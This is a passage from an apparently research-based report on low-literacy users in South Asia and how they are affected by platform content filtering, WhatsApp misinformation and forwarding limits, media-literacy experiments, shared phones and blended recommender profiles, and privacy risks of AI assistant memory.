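The Amharic case probably involves two failures, poor detection and ranking by engagement. Filters are supposed to remove posts that break the platform's rules before they appear. If the filters can't recognise sexual or hateful content in a language, the platform ranks those posts by predicted engagement along with the rest, which may favour shocking material. Better training data could improve the filters' ability to detect such posts, but ranking by engagement is the wrong objective, and it makes each missed post do more damage.

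Filters can miss much of the hateful content in Arabic, which is widely spoken in North Africa. *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022) looked for Arabic videos attacking religious minorities and found that about 84% of those it identified had gone undetected as of September 2021. Hateful videos made up about 15% of the recommendations it examined. YouTube may have improved in the five years since, and without the same test in English, it is unclear how much of the problem was due to the language.

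Evidence from India is newer but less informative about detection. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Social Media and Hate Speech in India* (2025) accuses platforms of failing to enforce their own rules in 2024. The group's India Hate Lab then documented 1,319 hate speech events in 2025, 13% more than the year before, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's Hate Speech Crisis and the Myth of Neutral Platforms* (2026). Videos of 1,278 of these events first appeared on social media, 942 of them on Facebook. These numbers don't measure how many people the ranking showed the videos to or how many videos the platforms later removed. The group campaigns against hate speech and looks for it, so its collection isn't a sample of what an ordinary user sees.

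A fair comparison between languages would report similar rule-breaking posts to the platform in English, Hindi, Bhojpuri and Amharic, and record how many it removed and how quickly. *Deradicalizing YouTube* suggests that viewers can help by reporting hateful videos and answering them in the comments. Reporting usually requires finding the right item in a written menu, and answering usually requires typing, so platforms will get the least feedback from viewers who can do neither.

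## Misinformation on WhatsApp

Suppose Kamla's nephew sees the tonic video in his feed and sends it to the family's WhatsApp group. Her husband forwards it to a group of neighbours, and one of them forwards it to cousins in the next district. A recommender showed the nephew the video, but people spread it from there. WhatsApp lists private chats by their latest message, not by predicted engagement, and everyone in a group receives every message in the order it arrives.

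WhatsApp is a useful comparison with ranked feeds because it doesn't order messages by engagement. If false claims also spread widely there, engagement ranking can't be the only reason they spread, and removing it wouldn't be enough to stop them. The comparison is imperfect because a forwarded video may have come from a ranked feed.

### How a message travels

A WhatsApp message spreads as far as people forward it. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the most viral material is video, images and audio that people can easily pass between chats, and that it travels almost anonymously. Recipients see who sent it to them, but usually not who made it or when.

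*Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2020) describes an example from northern India in 2018. Pictures of dead children, supposedly victims of a kidnapping network, circulated on WhatsApp, and villagers in Meerut beat a young man they took for one of the kidnappers. The pictures were from a chemical weapons attack in Syria five years earlier.

End-to-end encryption means that only the sender's and recipients' phones can decode a message, so WhatsApp can't check private chats for false claims or tell researchers how many people saw one. Researchers have to join large public groups, study what people send to fact-checkers, or ask people what they remember. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) cites an estimate that up to 13% of the images in large public groups during India's 2019 election were false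 or misleading. The figure for family groups is unknown.

Political parties have used WhatsApp groups on a large scale. Before the 2019 election, India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) planned groups for each of the country's 927,533 polling booths, according to Badrinathan. Groups could then have up to 256 members, so even one per booth could have held about 237 million people. In a survey from that period, a sixth of respondents said they belonged to a group started by a party or politician. Badrinathan also cites a report that the BJP told volunteers to sort voters by religion, caste and age so that each group could get its own messages. This sorting does by hand, to win votes, part of what a recommender system does to increase viewing time.

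Channels, which WhatsApp introduced in 2023, are closer to a feed than private chats are. An organisation or celebrity posts to any number of followers, who can forward the posts to their own chats. WhatsApp suggests channels to follow, partly by country and popularity. It doesn't encrypt channels end to end by default, so researchers can study public ones directly. Findings about private chats may not apply to channels, and nobody appears to have measured how WhatsApp's suggestions affect what low-literacy users see.

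### Forwarding labels and limits

WhatsApp can't judge what a private message says, but it can slow forwarding. Users can normally forward a message to at most five chats at a time. Since 2020, they can forward a message to only one chat at a time if it is at least five forwards away from its original sender. Such messages carry a double arrow and the label "Forwarded many times". An encrypted count of forwards travels with each message, so the app can apply these rules without the company reading the text.

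Small changes in forwarding can have large effects because each new reader may forward the message again:

New readers per reader = share of readers who forward × chats per forwarder × new readers per chat

Suppose 1% of readers forward a rumour to five groups each, and 40 people in each group haven't seen it. Each reader then leads to an average of 0.01 × 5 × 40 = 2 new readers, so the number of new readers doubles at each step. If forwarders can choose only one group, the average falls to 0.4 and the rumour dies out. A thousand readers would then lead to about 670 more in total.

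In groups where 150 people haven't seen the rumour, though, the figure is 1.5 even with the limit, and the rumour keeps growing. WhatsApp groups can now have up to 1,024 members. The limit applies to each act of forwarding, so a determined person can forward the message again, or copy the text into a new message and restart the count. A party volunteer with a list of groups will presumably do this more often than Kamla's husband. The limits should therefore hinder casual forwarding more than organised campaigns.

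In April 2020, WhatsApp said that its new forwarding limit had cut the number of highly forwarded messages by 70%. Outsiders can't check that figure. It covers jokes, prayers and accurate health advice as well as rumours, and it leaves out messages that people copied and pasted instead of forwarding. The limit probably slowed the spread of the most viral material, but the figure doesn't show how much less misinformation people saw, or whether they believed less of it.

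WhatsApp's "Forwarded many times" label probably helps low-literacy users even less. Someone who can't read the words sees only a double arrow, which means nothing to her unless somebody explains it. She could reasonably take it as a sign that many people thought the message worth sending.

### A few weeks with less WhatsApp

Researchers can't remove false messages from encrypted chats, but they can pay people to see fewer messages overall. Ventura and colleagues tested this approach with more than 700 WhatsApp users before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They randomly assigned some of them to turn off automatic downloads of images, video and audio for three weeks and not to open any manually. A few days after the vote, all participants said which of several headlines they had seen before and which they thought were true.

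Recall of false rumours fell by 0.38 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average person down to about the 35th percentile of the comparison group. Recall of true news also fell, but by less. Belief in the false rumours didn't change on average, and neither did political polarisation or well-being.

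Within that average, people who had been getting political messages several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who rarely got them became worse. Heavy users may have improved because they saw rumours repeated less often, so the claims felt less familiar. The decline among light users is harder to explain, though they may have lost some of the little political news they had.

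*Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to India, South Africa and Brazil in 2024. Some participants avoided multimedia for four weeks before an election. Others limited their WhatsApp use to ten minutes a day according to the abstract, or five according to the team's conference slides. The comparison group changed its behaviour for only three days. Of the 2,426 people who enrolled, 2,220 were in the final sample: 653 in India, 742 in South Africa and 825 in Brazil.

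Both changes reduced exposure to misinformation and to uncivil political discussion, but participants also kept up less with political news. They were no better than the comparison group at telling four true headlines from four false ones. Their feelings about parties, candidates and ethnic or religious groups didn't change either. They reported being happier and less anxious, particularly if they had replaced WhatsApp with offline activities, though they knew they had cut down and some may have expected to feel better. The 2022 Brazilian experiment had found no such benefit, perhaps because it was smaller and shorter.

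These experiments are good evidence that WhatsApp exposes people to rumours, but weaker evidence that the exposure has no effect on belief. A month's break can't undo years of earlier messages, and participants' relatives still received the rumours and could repeat them in person. The results resemble those of Kalra's experiment with random feeds, which reduced the amount of toxic material people saw but didn't measurably change their political attitudes.

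Avoiding multimedia would be a much greater loss for a low-literacy user than it was for most of these participants. She would lose her voice notes along with the rumours, and would be left with text messages she can't read.

### An hour's lesson and a four-month course

Teaching people to judge messages avoids that drawback. The simplest way to do this is to give them a list of tips. *A Digital Media Literacy Intervention Increases Discernment Between Mainstream and False News* (Guess, Lerner et al., 2020) tested six tips based on ones that Facebook and WhatsApp had publicised in India, such as being sceptical of shocking headlines. In an online sample of 3,273 Hindi speakers, mostly graduates, the tips cut the share of false headlines that people rated accurate from 49% to 44%, and the share of true headlines from 63% to 60%. A few weeks later, the effect was no longer detectable.

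They also sent interviewers to read the headlines aloud to 3,744 people in four mostly rural constituencies of Uttar Pradesh, Kamla's state. The tips had no measurable effect on this group. Limited schooling is one possible reason, as only 6% were graduates. But judging online headlines was also an unfamiliar task, since only 11% used WhatsApp. Among those who used it, the tips seemed to work about as well as they did online, although the estimate is very imprecise.

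Badrinathan tried a full lesson in Gaya, a city in Bihar, during the 2019 election. Interviewers visited people at home for 45 to 60 minutes and showed them how to trace a picture's origin with an image search and how to use a fact-checking website. The interviewers then went through four false political stories and explained why each was wrong. Half of the people who got the lesson saw stories that favoured the BJP, and the other half saw stories that favoured its opponents. The comparison group heard about plastic pollution instead. About two weeks later, the same team of interviewers returned and showed everyone 14 news stories, 12 of them false.

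On average, the lesson made no detectable difference. Its effect differed by party only for false stories that favoured the BJP, the ruling party. People who didn't support the BJP spotted 0.277 more of these stories than similar people who hadn't had the lesson, while BJP supporters spotted 0.135 fewer. The published version of the study (2021) also reports that the lesson made BJP supporters significantly worse at identifying false stories that suited them.

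The adverse effect was small. Across the six such stories, 0.135 amounts to about one extra mistake for every seven BJP supporters. Some of them may have recognised a story as false and defended their party anyway, as Badrinathan suggests, especially with an election under way. Guess and colleagues found no consistent sign that their tips worked differently on stories that suited people's politics, so teaching may not generally carry this risk.

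A longer course in the same state had much better results. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 583 villages to classes on either misinformation or conversational English. The table compares the misinformation course with the earlier lesson.

| | One-hour lesson | Four-month course |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,224 adults with their own phone and WhatsApp | 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 |
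| Teaching | One home visit | Four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework |
| Examples | Party politics | Health |
| Timing | During a national election | Before a national election |
| Average effect on telling true from false | None detected | 0.32 SD better |

Pupils learned to notice emotional language, to ask who would know about a subject, and to look for the "forwarded many times" label. They also role-played answering a parent who repeats a false claim at dinner. Only two of the eight stories in the final test had come up in class, so the pupils were not just remembering answers. They also became a little more doubtful of true stories, but when the team phoned 2,059 of them four months later, that effect had gone. The improvement on health stories was still 0.26 standard deviations, and on political stories, which the course had never covered, it was 0.31.

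The course improved pupils' beliefs more than their willingness to act. Pupils said they were less likely to share false stories, but not more likely to correct a friend. Boys became more willing to help counter misinformation but girls didn't, which the researchers attribute to norms that discourage girls from confronting people in public. The researchers did not measure actual message forwarding, and only 19% of the pupils used the internet at all, so the course's effect on WhatsApp messages is inferred.

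Of the two Bihar studies, the home-visit study was large enough to detect the 0.32 SD effect found in the course study. It had 1,224 participants, two-thirds of whom received the lesson, giving a standard error of about 0.06 SD. One likely reason for the different results is that the course involved more teaching. Pupils attended three classes on average, or about four and a half hours, and each class reviewed earlier material. Politics may matter as much. The home visitors corrected partisan stories while campaigners were visiting the same homes, whereas the course covered only health and came from a state agency that many parents trusted.

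People in Gaya also had less room to improve, since they correctly classified 9.91 of the 12 false stories on average. The home visit relied on tools that require reading, such as a fact-checking website, while the course relied on discussion. Because the studies differ in all these ways, nobody can tell which difference mattered most. A trial that gave some villages one class and others four would help.

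Amar and colleagues found no consistent difference by party. This is only weak evidence that politics no longer interfered, because the government partnership kept them from asking families which party they supported. Instead, they estimated each family's party from what local leaders said about how each caste group voted.

The course cost about $4.84 per pupil, and the researchers estimate that it would cost less than $1 with existing schoolteachers and no start-up expenses. But they had hired teachers for the course because absence is common in Bihar's schools, so the cheaper version might not work as well.

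### Fact-checkers, relatives and the duty to warn

A tipline lets people ask about a message by forwarding it to a fact-checking organisation's WhatsApp number. If the organisation has already checked the claim, it replies at once. Otherwise, a person investigates. Kamla could forward a video or a voice note without typing.

Shahi and Hale studied tiplines that six Indian organisations ran during state elections in 2021, during the country's second wave of COVID-19. They analysed 580 text claims from 451 users. Fact-checkers took an average of 2.15 days to answer a new claim in English, 2.98 in Hindi and 3.2 in Telugu, by which time a popular rumour may have stopped spreading.

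Fact-checkers gave no verdict of true, false or partly false on about 66% of the claims, and on 74% of those in Hindi. They marked these as inconclusive, outside their scope or in need of more detail. Many weren't rumours. One person asked for the capital of India, and another wrote in romanised Hindi that the matter was serious and somebody should please talk to them. These people apparently wanted a general helpline, which is closer to what an assistant inside WhatsApp offers than to fact-checking.

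The study measures who used tiplines and how quickly they got answers, but not whether the answers changed anyone's mind. It probably makes the service look better than it was, because it includes only claims that fact-checkers had processed. It also leaves out images, audio and video, although text made up only 37.6% of what people sent. With 451 users in a country that had more than 400 million WhatsApp accounts, the direct effect on belief must have been tiny. Tiplines may be more useful as an early warning, since other research cited by Shahi and Hale found that many claims reach tiplines before they appear in large public groups.

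*Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (Sohail, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) suggests why so few people check. The study involved 41 adults in low-paid factory, domestic and other jobs who described themselves as low-literate, and included interviews in Urdu with 30 of them. Several knew how to verify a story by looking for it on the YouTube channels of established news organisations, but one said this took 15 to 20 minutes. Most relied on whether a video looked real and who had sent it, and asked an elder or an educated relative if they were unsure.

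Many participants described forwarding as a duty. One said, "We send it to each other so that no one falls into trouble." Forwarding can be reasonable even for someone who doubts the message. If Kamla hears that a batch of pesticide is poisonous, warning her sister takes a few seconds, while staying silent could do serious harm if the rumour is true. Others said they kept quiet when in doubt, especially about religion, where they feared the sin of spreading a falsehood. People may describe their motives generously in an interview, and 30 interviews can't show how common each motive is. But if much of the forwarding comes from a sense of duty, a warning that sharing is careless won't address people's reasons for doing it.

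The team then designed an app called Pehchaan with some of the participants, who wanted to ask questions by voice, hear the reasons for a verdict, and have something they could send back to the family group. Fifteen people tried a prototype in which a researcher secretly played the part of the AI, and they found it easy to use. The team did not test whether it helped them recognise false claims.

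Other research gives some support to the wish for something to send back. Shahi and Hale cite a study that found people often pass on corrections from someone close to them. For Kamla, a spoken correction from her son would probably have more effect than the same correction from an unknown number.

### Does low literacy cause belief in falsehoods?

The two Indian samples in the study by Guess and colleagues seem to suggest that it does. The table shows how people rated headlines without the tips, except that the face-to-face figures cover the whole group, in which the tips made no difference.

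| | Online sample | Face-to-face sample |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 76% | 6% |
| WhatsApp users | 90% | 11% |
| Rated false headlines accurate | 49% | 62% |
| Rated true headlines accurate | 63% | 72% |
| Gap between true and false | 14 points | 10 points |

The less-schooled group believed more of the false headlines, but also more of the true ones. Most of the difference arose because this group was readier to call any headline accurate, and the groups differed by only four points in telling true from false. Some people may have agreed out of politeness to the interviewer, as the Bangalore drivers may have done when they praised the worse video. The groups also differed in age, caste and sex, and the researchers had chosen the rural constituencies partly for their religious polarisation. Very few people in the less-schooled group used WhatsApp, so most of them must have picked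 up their beliefs elsewhere.

All 406 people in Badrinathan's comparison group used WhatsApp. The more educated among them spotted more false stories, which fits the claim about literacy. But those with greater digital literacy spotted fewer, perhaps because they spent more time online and saw more rumours. Only a fifth of the households interviewers approached had anyone who qualified for the study, so the people with the least schooling were probably missing. Education is also correlated with income, caste and social circle, any of which could explain why more educated people spotted more false stories.

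Political identity matters, but less than is often assumed. For 10 of the 12 false stories, belief was higher among people whose party the story favoured, but the largest gap between BJP supporters and others was about nine percentage points. More people overall also believed the stories that favoured the BJP. This could be due to the party's larger messaging operation or to the number of its supporters in the sample, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

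Trust may explain more, particularly among people who are new to the internet. Badrinathan quotes a woman in Bihar who had recently bought a smartphone and said of the news on it, "I feel like God is directly communicating with me." Older sources, such as family, can be just as persuasive. In the villages that got English classes instead of the course on misinformation, 55% of pupils believed that exorcism cures snake bites. Few of these pupils had a phone, and they relied mostly on their families for information.

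Those families provide the strongest evidence against a simple literacy explanation. Four months after the course, the pupils' parents and guardians were 0.27 SD better at telling true health stories from false ones, although they had attended no classes. Mothers in the study had typically left school by the fifth grade, and they hadn't learned to read in the meantime. The parents' beliefs changed after their children, whom they trusted, brought home handouts and homework and presumably talked about them. The improvement appeared reliably only for health stories, so the parents may have learned particular facts rather than a general skill.

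Literacy is still relevant. Kamla can't read the comments calling the tonic seller a fraud, search for his name or use a fact-checking website, so she has a harder time correcting a false belief by herself. To measure that effect, researchers would need to choose some adults at random and give them reading lessons that never mention misinformation. If those adults later believed fewer rumours than neighbours who weren't chosen, literacy itself would explain part of the difference.

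## Several people on one phone

Kamla's husband owns the phone, their son uses it most evenings, and the video app and the assistant treat all three as one user. Software that works out who is holding the phone could help, but it is hard to build well and can harm people who rely on nobody knowing which family member asked what.

### Borrowing, joint use and supervision

A borrower uses someone else's phone for a while, with permission. In joint use, several people treat one phone as their own. In supervised use, another person types for the user, reads the screen with her or later checks what she did. This can happen even on a phone she owns. One household may do all of these in a day. Kamla borrows her husband's phone, and if her son types her question, he learns what she is asking.

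Surveys of phone sharing count different groups of people. *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) reports a Google survey in which 73% of Indian smartphone users shared a phone with someone in their household, compared with 40% in Kenya, 39% in Nigeria, 31% in Brazil and 9% in Germany. GSMA's figures are much lower and differ sharply by sex. GSMA counts only people who go online without owning an internet-enabled phone, so its figures leave out a husband who lends his phone to his wife.

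| Internet users without their own internet-enabled phone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| India, 2022 | 19% | 8% |
| India, 2024 | 18% | 7% |
| Pakistan, 2024 | 35% | 6% |
| Pakistan, 2025 | 28% | 4% |

The 2022 figures are from Business Standard, and the 2025 figures are from *Pakistan's mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%* (Hussain, 2026), a news report on GSMA's latest survey. TelecomLead reports that women in Ethiopia also depend on someone else's phone much more than men do.

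Borrowing by Pakistani women probably fell less than the table suggests. The share of women who were online rose from 45% to 53% between the two surveys, with all the growth among women who had their own internet phone. The share of all women who were online without one fell only from about 16% to 15%.

Sharing a phone can also limit how much its owner uses the internet. In Pakistan, 17% of men online said that sharing a phone kept them from using the internet more, although only 4% lacked an internet phone of their own. Most of the men who said this must therefore have been lending their own phones.

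Researchers can use phone records to detect sharing without relying on what people tell an interviewer. In *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo*, Aiken, Thakur and Blumenstock (2021) analysed 1.51 billion calls and texts from Togo's entire mobile network. They counted a SIM card as shared if it appeared in more than one SIM slot within a month, and a slot as shared if it held more than one SIM in that time. By this measure, 22% of SIMs and 7% of slots were shared.

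They consider these figures a lower bound, because two people who use one phone with one SIM, as Kamla and her son do, look like a single person. But the measure can also overcount, because someone who moves a SIM to a new phone, or to the other slot of the same phone, counts as sharing. The comparisons between groups are probably more useful than the totals. Among people who had registered for a cash-aid programme, sharing was most common among women, the young and rural residents. Sending the aid by phone to a randomly chosen group of these registrants increased sharing slightly.

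The most direct evidence on literacy dates from 2009. Aiken and colleagues cite a survey of 32,748 people in Kenya that year, in which 85% used a phone but only 44% owned one. Sharing was highest, relative to ownership, among groups that included illiterate people, women, farmers and the poor. A smaller survey in Rwanda the same year found no significant difference by education.

### One profile for two people

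Suppose the son makes 80% of the taps on the family's video account and Kamla makes 20%. A simple recommender would learn a single set of tastes for the account, which is roughly an average weighted by who taps most:

Account score = 0.8 × son's score + 0.2 × Kamla's score

| Video | Kamla's score | Son's score | Account score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cricket highlights | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Comedy sketch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
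| Wheat disease | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.26 |

Kamla's favourite ranks last even when she is holding the phone. The ranking still predicts the account's next tap well, because that tap will probably be her son's. A company that checked only the account's overall engagement would therefore see nothing wrong.

The wheat video would come first only if Kamla made more than half the taps, and her share may well shrink. If she gets bored with cricket and her share drops to 10%, the wheat video's score falls to 0.18. Many people who borrow a phone start with a low share. Among Pakistani women online in 2025, 94% of those with their own internet phone went online every day, compared with 48% of those without one. The gap was much smaller in India in GSMA's 2024 survey, at 94% and 86%, so an Indian borrower may make a larger share of the taps.

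Real recommenders are usually less crude than this. Many give extra weight to recent taps, and some can learn that an account has several interests. How much that helps Kamla depends on how well a system can tell her taps from her son's.

### Telling people apart by what they watch

Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2012), in *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, tried to detect shared accounts from film ratings alone. They described each film by 10 or 30 numbers, extracted from everybody's ratings, and gave each person a matching set of weights. The model predicts a rating by multiplying the two and adding the results:

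Rating = Σ (person's weight × film's number) + person's baseline + random error

The baseline allows for people who rate everything high or low. Two people with different tastes need two sets of weights, so the method divides the account's films at random between two imaginary people. It finds the weights that best fit each person's ratings, moves each film to the person whose weights predict its rating better, then recalculates the weights and repeats. Two sets of weights always fit at least as well as one, so the method calls an account shared only if the fit improves enough.

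To test this, the researchers merged the two members' ratings in each of 272 real households, where they knew who had rated what. Given one shared account and one individual account, the method correctly identified which was shared about 77% of the time. Its accuracy was 98% when the shared accounts combined pairs of strangers on Netflix. Family members presumably have more similar tastes than strangers do, which makes them harder to separate. A blended profile also does less harm to people who like the same things.

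Working out who rated each film was harder. The method did clearly better than chance in only 41% of the real households. Its estimate of how many accounts were shared also depended heavily on how strict the test was. Among 54,390 Netflix accounts with at least 500 ratings, a cautious version flagged 4,072 and a looser one flagged 17,558. Nobody could check either number, although one flagged account split neatly into fantasy and romantic films.

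Knowing that two people share an account doesn't reveal which of them has just opened the app. Zhang and colleagues suggest filling half the screen with top picks for each person. In their test, lists of six films made this way matched people's actual favourites 14% better than lists from a single profile. But predictions of ordinary ratings got about 14% worse, because the two people agreed on most films and splitting the data left fewer ratings to learn from. Combining the separate profiles with the shared one improved both results.

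For the invented household, this arrangement would make the feed half wheat and half cricket instead of all cricket. Kamla's average score would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and her son's would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Weighted by taps, the account's average would fall from 0.74 to 0.50. A company that ranks by engagement has little reason to accept that drop, so better detection of shared accounts would not be enough to fix Kamla's feed.

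Later systems use the order in which people watch things. In *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared Account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to find "user roles", such as parents and children, because roles are fewer and easier to tell apart than individual people. They trained it on smart-TV viewing and on Amazon histories that they had merged at random, and it predicted the next item better than earlier methods. They acknowledge that the merged histories are unrealistic.

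The system in *Reinforcement Learning-enhanced Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that usually only one person uses an account at a time. It groups the account's past behaviour into hidden users, then uses the latest actions to estimate which of them is active. It outperformed earlier methods, but predicting the next video well doesn't prove that the hidden users correspond to real members of the household. Two of them could just as easily be the same son on a school night and on a Sunday.

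A system like this might help Kamla after she taps a wheat video, because the tap would shift the feed towards farming. But her first screen would still be full of cricket. If she can't type a search and watches a match because nothing else is offered, the system will identify her as her son. Turning on voice search at the start of each session would probably give the system better evidence of who is using the phone.

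### Who loses from being identified

Although a blended profile gives bad recommendations, Zhang and colleagues suggest that sharing an account may partly protect privacy, even unintentionally, because it conceals who lives in a household and what they are like. They warn that separating the users could expose this information to advertisers. Guo and colleagues likewise note that mixing several people's behaviour makes it harder for an attacker to infer one person's traits.

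The nearest threat to a user's privacy may be a relative. Suppose a young woman watches two videos about contraception on her husband's phone. In a blended feed dominated by cricket, they may have no visible effect. A system that recognises her as a separate user will recommend more videos like them, and if it then misidentifies her husband as her, he will see them. Showing everybody's top picks at once is worse, since her interests will appear every time he opens the app.

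So the better a system serves a hidden user, the more it can reveal about her. A company could reduce this conflict by separating users' tastes only for harmless subjects such as crops and cricket, and by discarding any record of health videos as soon as the app closes. Anyone who wanted more health videos would then have to search for them each time. This would be a real drawback for Kamla, who finds searching hard, but she can recover more easily from a poor recommendation than from an exposed secret.

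### How women keep things private

Relatives often expect to look through a woman's phone. In a 2018 study, Sambasivan and colleagues asked women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh how they kept some privacy despite this. The women locked the phone or particular apps, deleted messages or whole histories, used private modes, and avoided doing some things on the phone at all. These habits protect them but also remove evidence of what they want. If a woman deletes every health video from her history, the app may choose videos as if nobody on the account cares about health.

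Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Around Stigma*, observed some of the same habits with an AI assistant. They built a WhatsApp chatbot about menstrual health, using GPT-4o and answers checked by a gynaecologist. Thirteen women at public colleges in Lahore used it for two weeks. Six of them shared a phone, four with their mother and two with a sister.

Of the six women who shared a phone, one archived the conversation, one deleted each message as soon as she had read it, and one deleted the whole chat when the study ended. All three shared the phone with their mother. The other three left the chat where it was because, they said, the only other person who used the phone was a female relative. Women with their own phones didn't delete or archive anything.

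Six people are too few to show how common these habits are, and none of them shared a phone with a husband or brother, who might be a greater worry. The participants were students aged 18 to 22, so they could all read a chat list and find the delete option. A woman who can't read would find that harder, and a relative who reads well could go through her messages without her knowing what he had found.

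The study also hints at what people avoid asking when someone else is present. In group workshops with 30 students, the subjects that came up included cramps, sanitary products and common myths. Users of the private chatbot asked about these too, but also about pregnancy, urinary infections, menopause and vaginal discharge, none of which had come up in the workshops. The two settings differed in other ways, so the presence of other people may not fully explain the contrast. Still, if Kamla can ask only through her son, a developer who studies her questions will probably conclude that she cares much more about wheat than about her own health.

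Phones themselves offer limited help. Kleidermacher and colleagues point out that manufacturers designed smartphones for one person. A family that shares a phone must either turn off the screen lock or tell everyone the code. Android can keep several users' apps and data separate, but manufacturers may leave this feature out, and it needs memory that many cheap phones lack. Android's guest mode is better suited to occasional borrowing.

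Other apps let users lock chosen apps with a PIN or keep a second copy of WhatsApp in a locked folder. Kleidermacher and colleagues warn that apps in such a folder often share storage and permissions, which weakens Android's usual protection. Relatives can also see a lock, and where they expect openness, they take a PIN on one app as a sign that the user has something to hide. They may not notice a deleted message. Shahnawaz and colleagues therefore argue for privacy features that other people can't easily see.

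### Memory, history and answers read aloud

An assistant with a memory can treat several people as one user, just as a feed can. After a month with Kamla's family, its notes might combine facts about different family members into a single user who grows wheat, has an English exam in March and worries about irregular bleeding. The next time the son asks for help with an essay, the assistant might harmlessly suggest writing about life on a farm, but it might also mention the bleeding and expose a relative's private worry.

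Stored facts can also make an answer worse without being revealed, since models sometimes answer differently depending on the schooling in a user's profile. If the notes say the user left school at age eight, the son may get less help than he needs for his exam.

None of the studies described here measures how often assistant memory harms people who share a phone. The evaluation of the Lahore chatbot comes closest, but it covered how women used the chatbot and what they thought of it. A researcher could start without recruiting households, by scripting two users on one account. The first would tell the assistant several private facts, the second would ask ordinary questions, and the researcher would count how many replies used or revealed those facts. The researcher would need interviews to learn what happens in a family after such a reply.

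The list of past chats is a separate risk, because anyone who opens the app can read it, even if the assistant remembers nothing. Deleting a chat may not erase the facts an assistant remembered from it, since some assistants store those separately. The women in Lahore could delete messages from their phones, but the research team still had its own logs. One participant asked who could read what she wrote, and said her questions would depend on whether that person was a woman.

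By late 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all had a temporary or incognito mode, which kept a conversation out of the visible history and the assistant's memory. WhatsApp could lock individual chats. These features help people who can find them, but they mostly depend on written menus or unfamiliar icons. A temporary chat also disappears, so Kamla couldn't play back the dose of urea when she got to the field.

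Separate accounts would solve more of the problem, but Kamla would need to sign in and out every time she borrowed the phone, and on WhatsApp she would also need her own phone number. A better default for a shared phone might be an assistant that starts each conversation afresh and remembers only what somebody asks it to. Kamla would then have to say every time that she can't read the label on the sack, but that is less of a nuisance than having her medical questions turn up when her son asks for help with his homework.

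No account setting can stop other people in the room from hearing speech. In the Lahore workshops, most of the women avoided voice input when they tried ChatGPT, and some tried it only for greetings. A chatbot user later said, "I feel hesitant in speaking out my problems loudly". These women could type instead, but a low-literacy user has to speak her question and listen to the answer. She can hold the phone to her ear for the answer, but others can still overhear her question.

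A home speaker can try to recognise each person's voice to identify who is asking, but relatives can still listen. In a 2019 study, Pearson and colleagues put 18 question-answering speakers in public places in Dharavi, a large slum in Mumbai. Half gave instant automated answers, and the other half gave answers from people after a delay. The speakers received more than 12,000 questions in 40 days.

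People will evidently talk to a machine that their neighbours can hear, and a public voice device without personal accounts has no user profiles to mix up. But its log contains only the questions people were willing to ask in the street. An assistant trained on that log could become very good at answering those questions while learning almost nothing about the ones people won't ask in public.

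## What assistants do for their users in practice

Kamla may put the wrong amount of urea on her field even if an assistant transcribes her question correctly and can give the right dose. She might leave out a detail that changes the answer, pick the wrong suggestion from a list, or find that no shop nearby sells the product. These problems don't show up in tests of speech recognition or a language model alone, but studies of people using the whole system can detect them if they record what people did as well as whether they liked the service.

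### Which assistants people can reach

For somebody who already sends voice notes, the easiest assistant to reach is one inside WhatsApp. In most countries this is now Meta AI, because WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has banned rival general-purpose assistants from the app since January 2026. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) lists the places where the law requires it to allow rivals. As of October 2026, these are Brazil, Türkiye and the countries of the European Economic Area. The list does not include India, Pakistan or any African country.

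Europe's exception came from a competition case in which the European Commission ordered Meta in June to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp until the investigation ends (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order applies for three years at most, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. In Brazil, Meta allows rival assistants on WhatsApp but charges them for each reply.

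The ban's effect on charities is less clear. Deccan Herald's *Meta discreetly revises policy to block rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp* quotes the policy as applying where AI is "the primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality", and Meta alone decides what counts. A clinic's booking service that uses a language model incidentally is presumably allowed. A farm adviser may not be, because although it covers only one subject, all it does is answer questions with AI. However, Meta's pricing page describes the ban as covering general-purpose assistants, which suggests that specialised advisers can stay for now.

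Since 1 October 2026, Meta has charged every business on the platform for each reply it sends, so three short voice notes cost more than one long one, although short ones are easier to follow. A business can send these replies only within 24 hours of hearing from the user. A charity that wanted to ask Kamla a week later whether her wheat had turned green would need another kind of message or a phone call.

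Phone lines work without WhatsApp or a smartphone. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) reports that India's Kilkari service, which calls women with recorded messages about maternal health, has reached more than 10 million subscribers. Kilkari has made about 1.2 million calls a day, but it doesn't answer questions. ThePrint reports that Indians can also make bank payments by calling a number and speaking Hindi, English or Telugu, even from a basic phone.

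ChatGPT reaches many people outside WhatsApp. India accounts for 16.5% of its traffic, according to South First's *India's ‘midnight doctor’ ChatGPT is getting diagnoses dangerously wrong* (2026). The article multiplies that share by India's population to get 231 million users, which is a mistake because 16.5% is a share of ChatGPT's worldwide traffic, not of India's population. The traffic figure also doesn't show how many users have trouble reading.

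### Medical advice that gets lost in conversation

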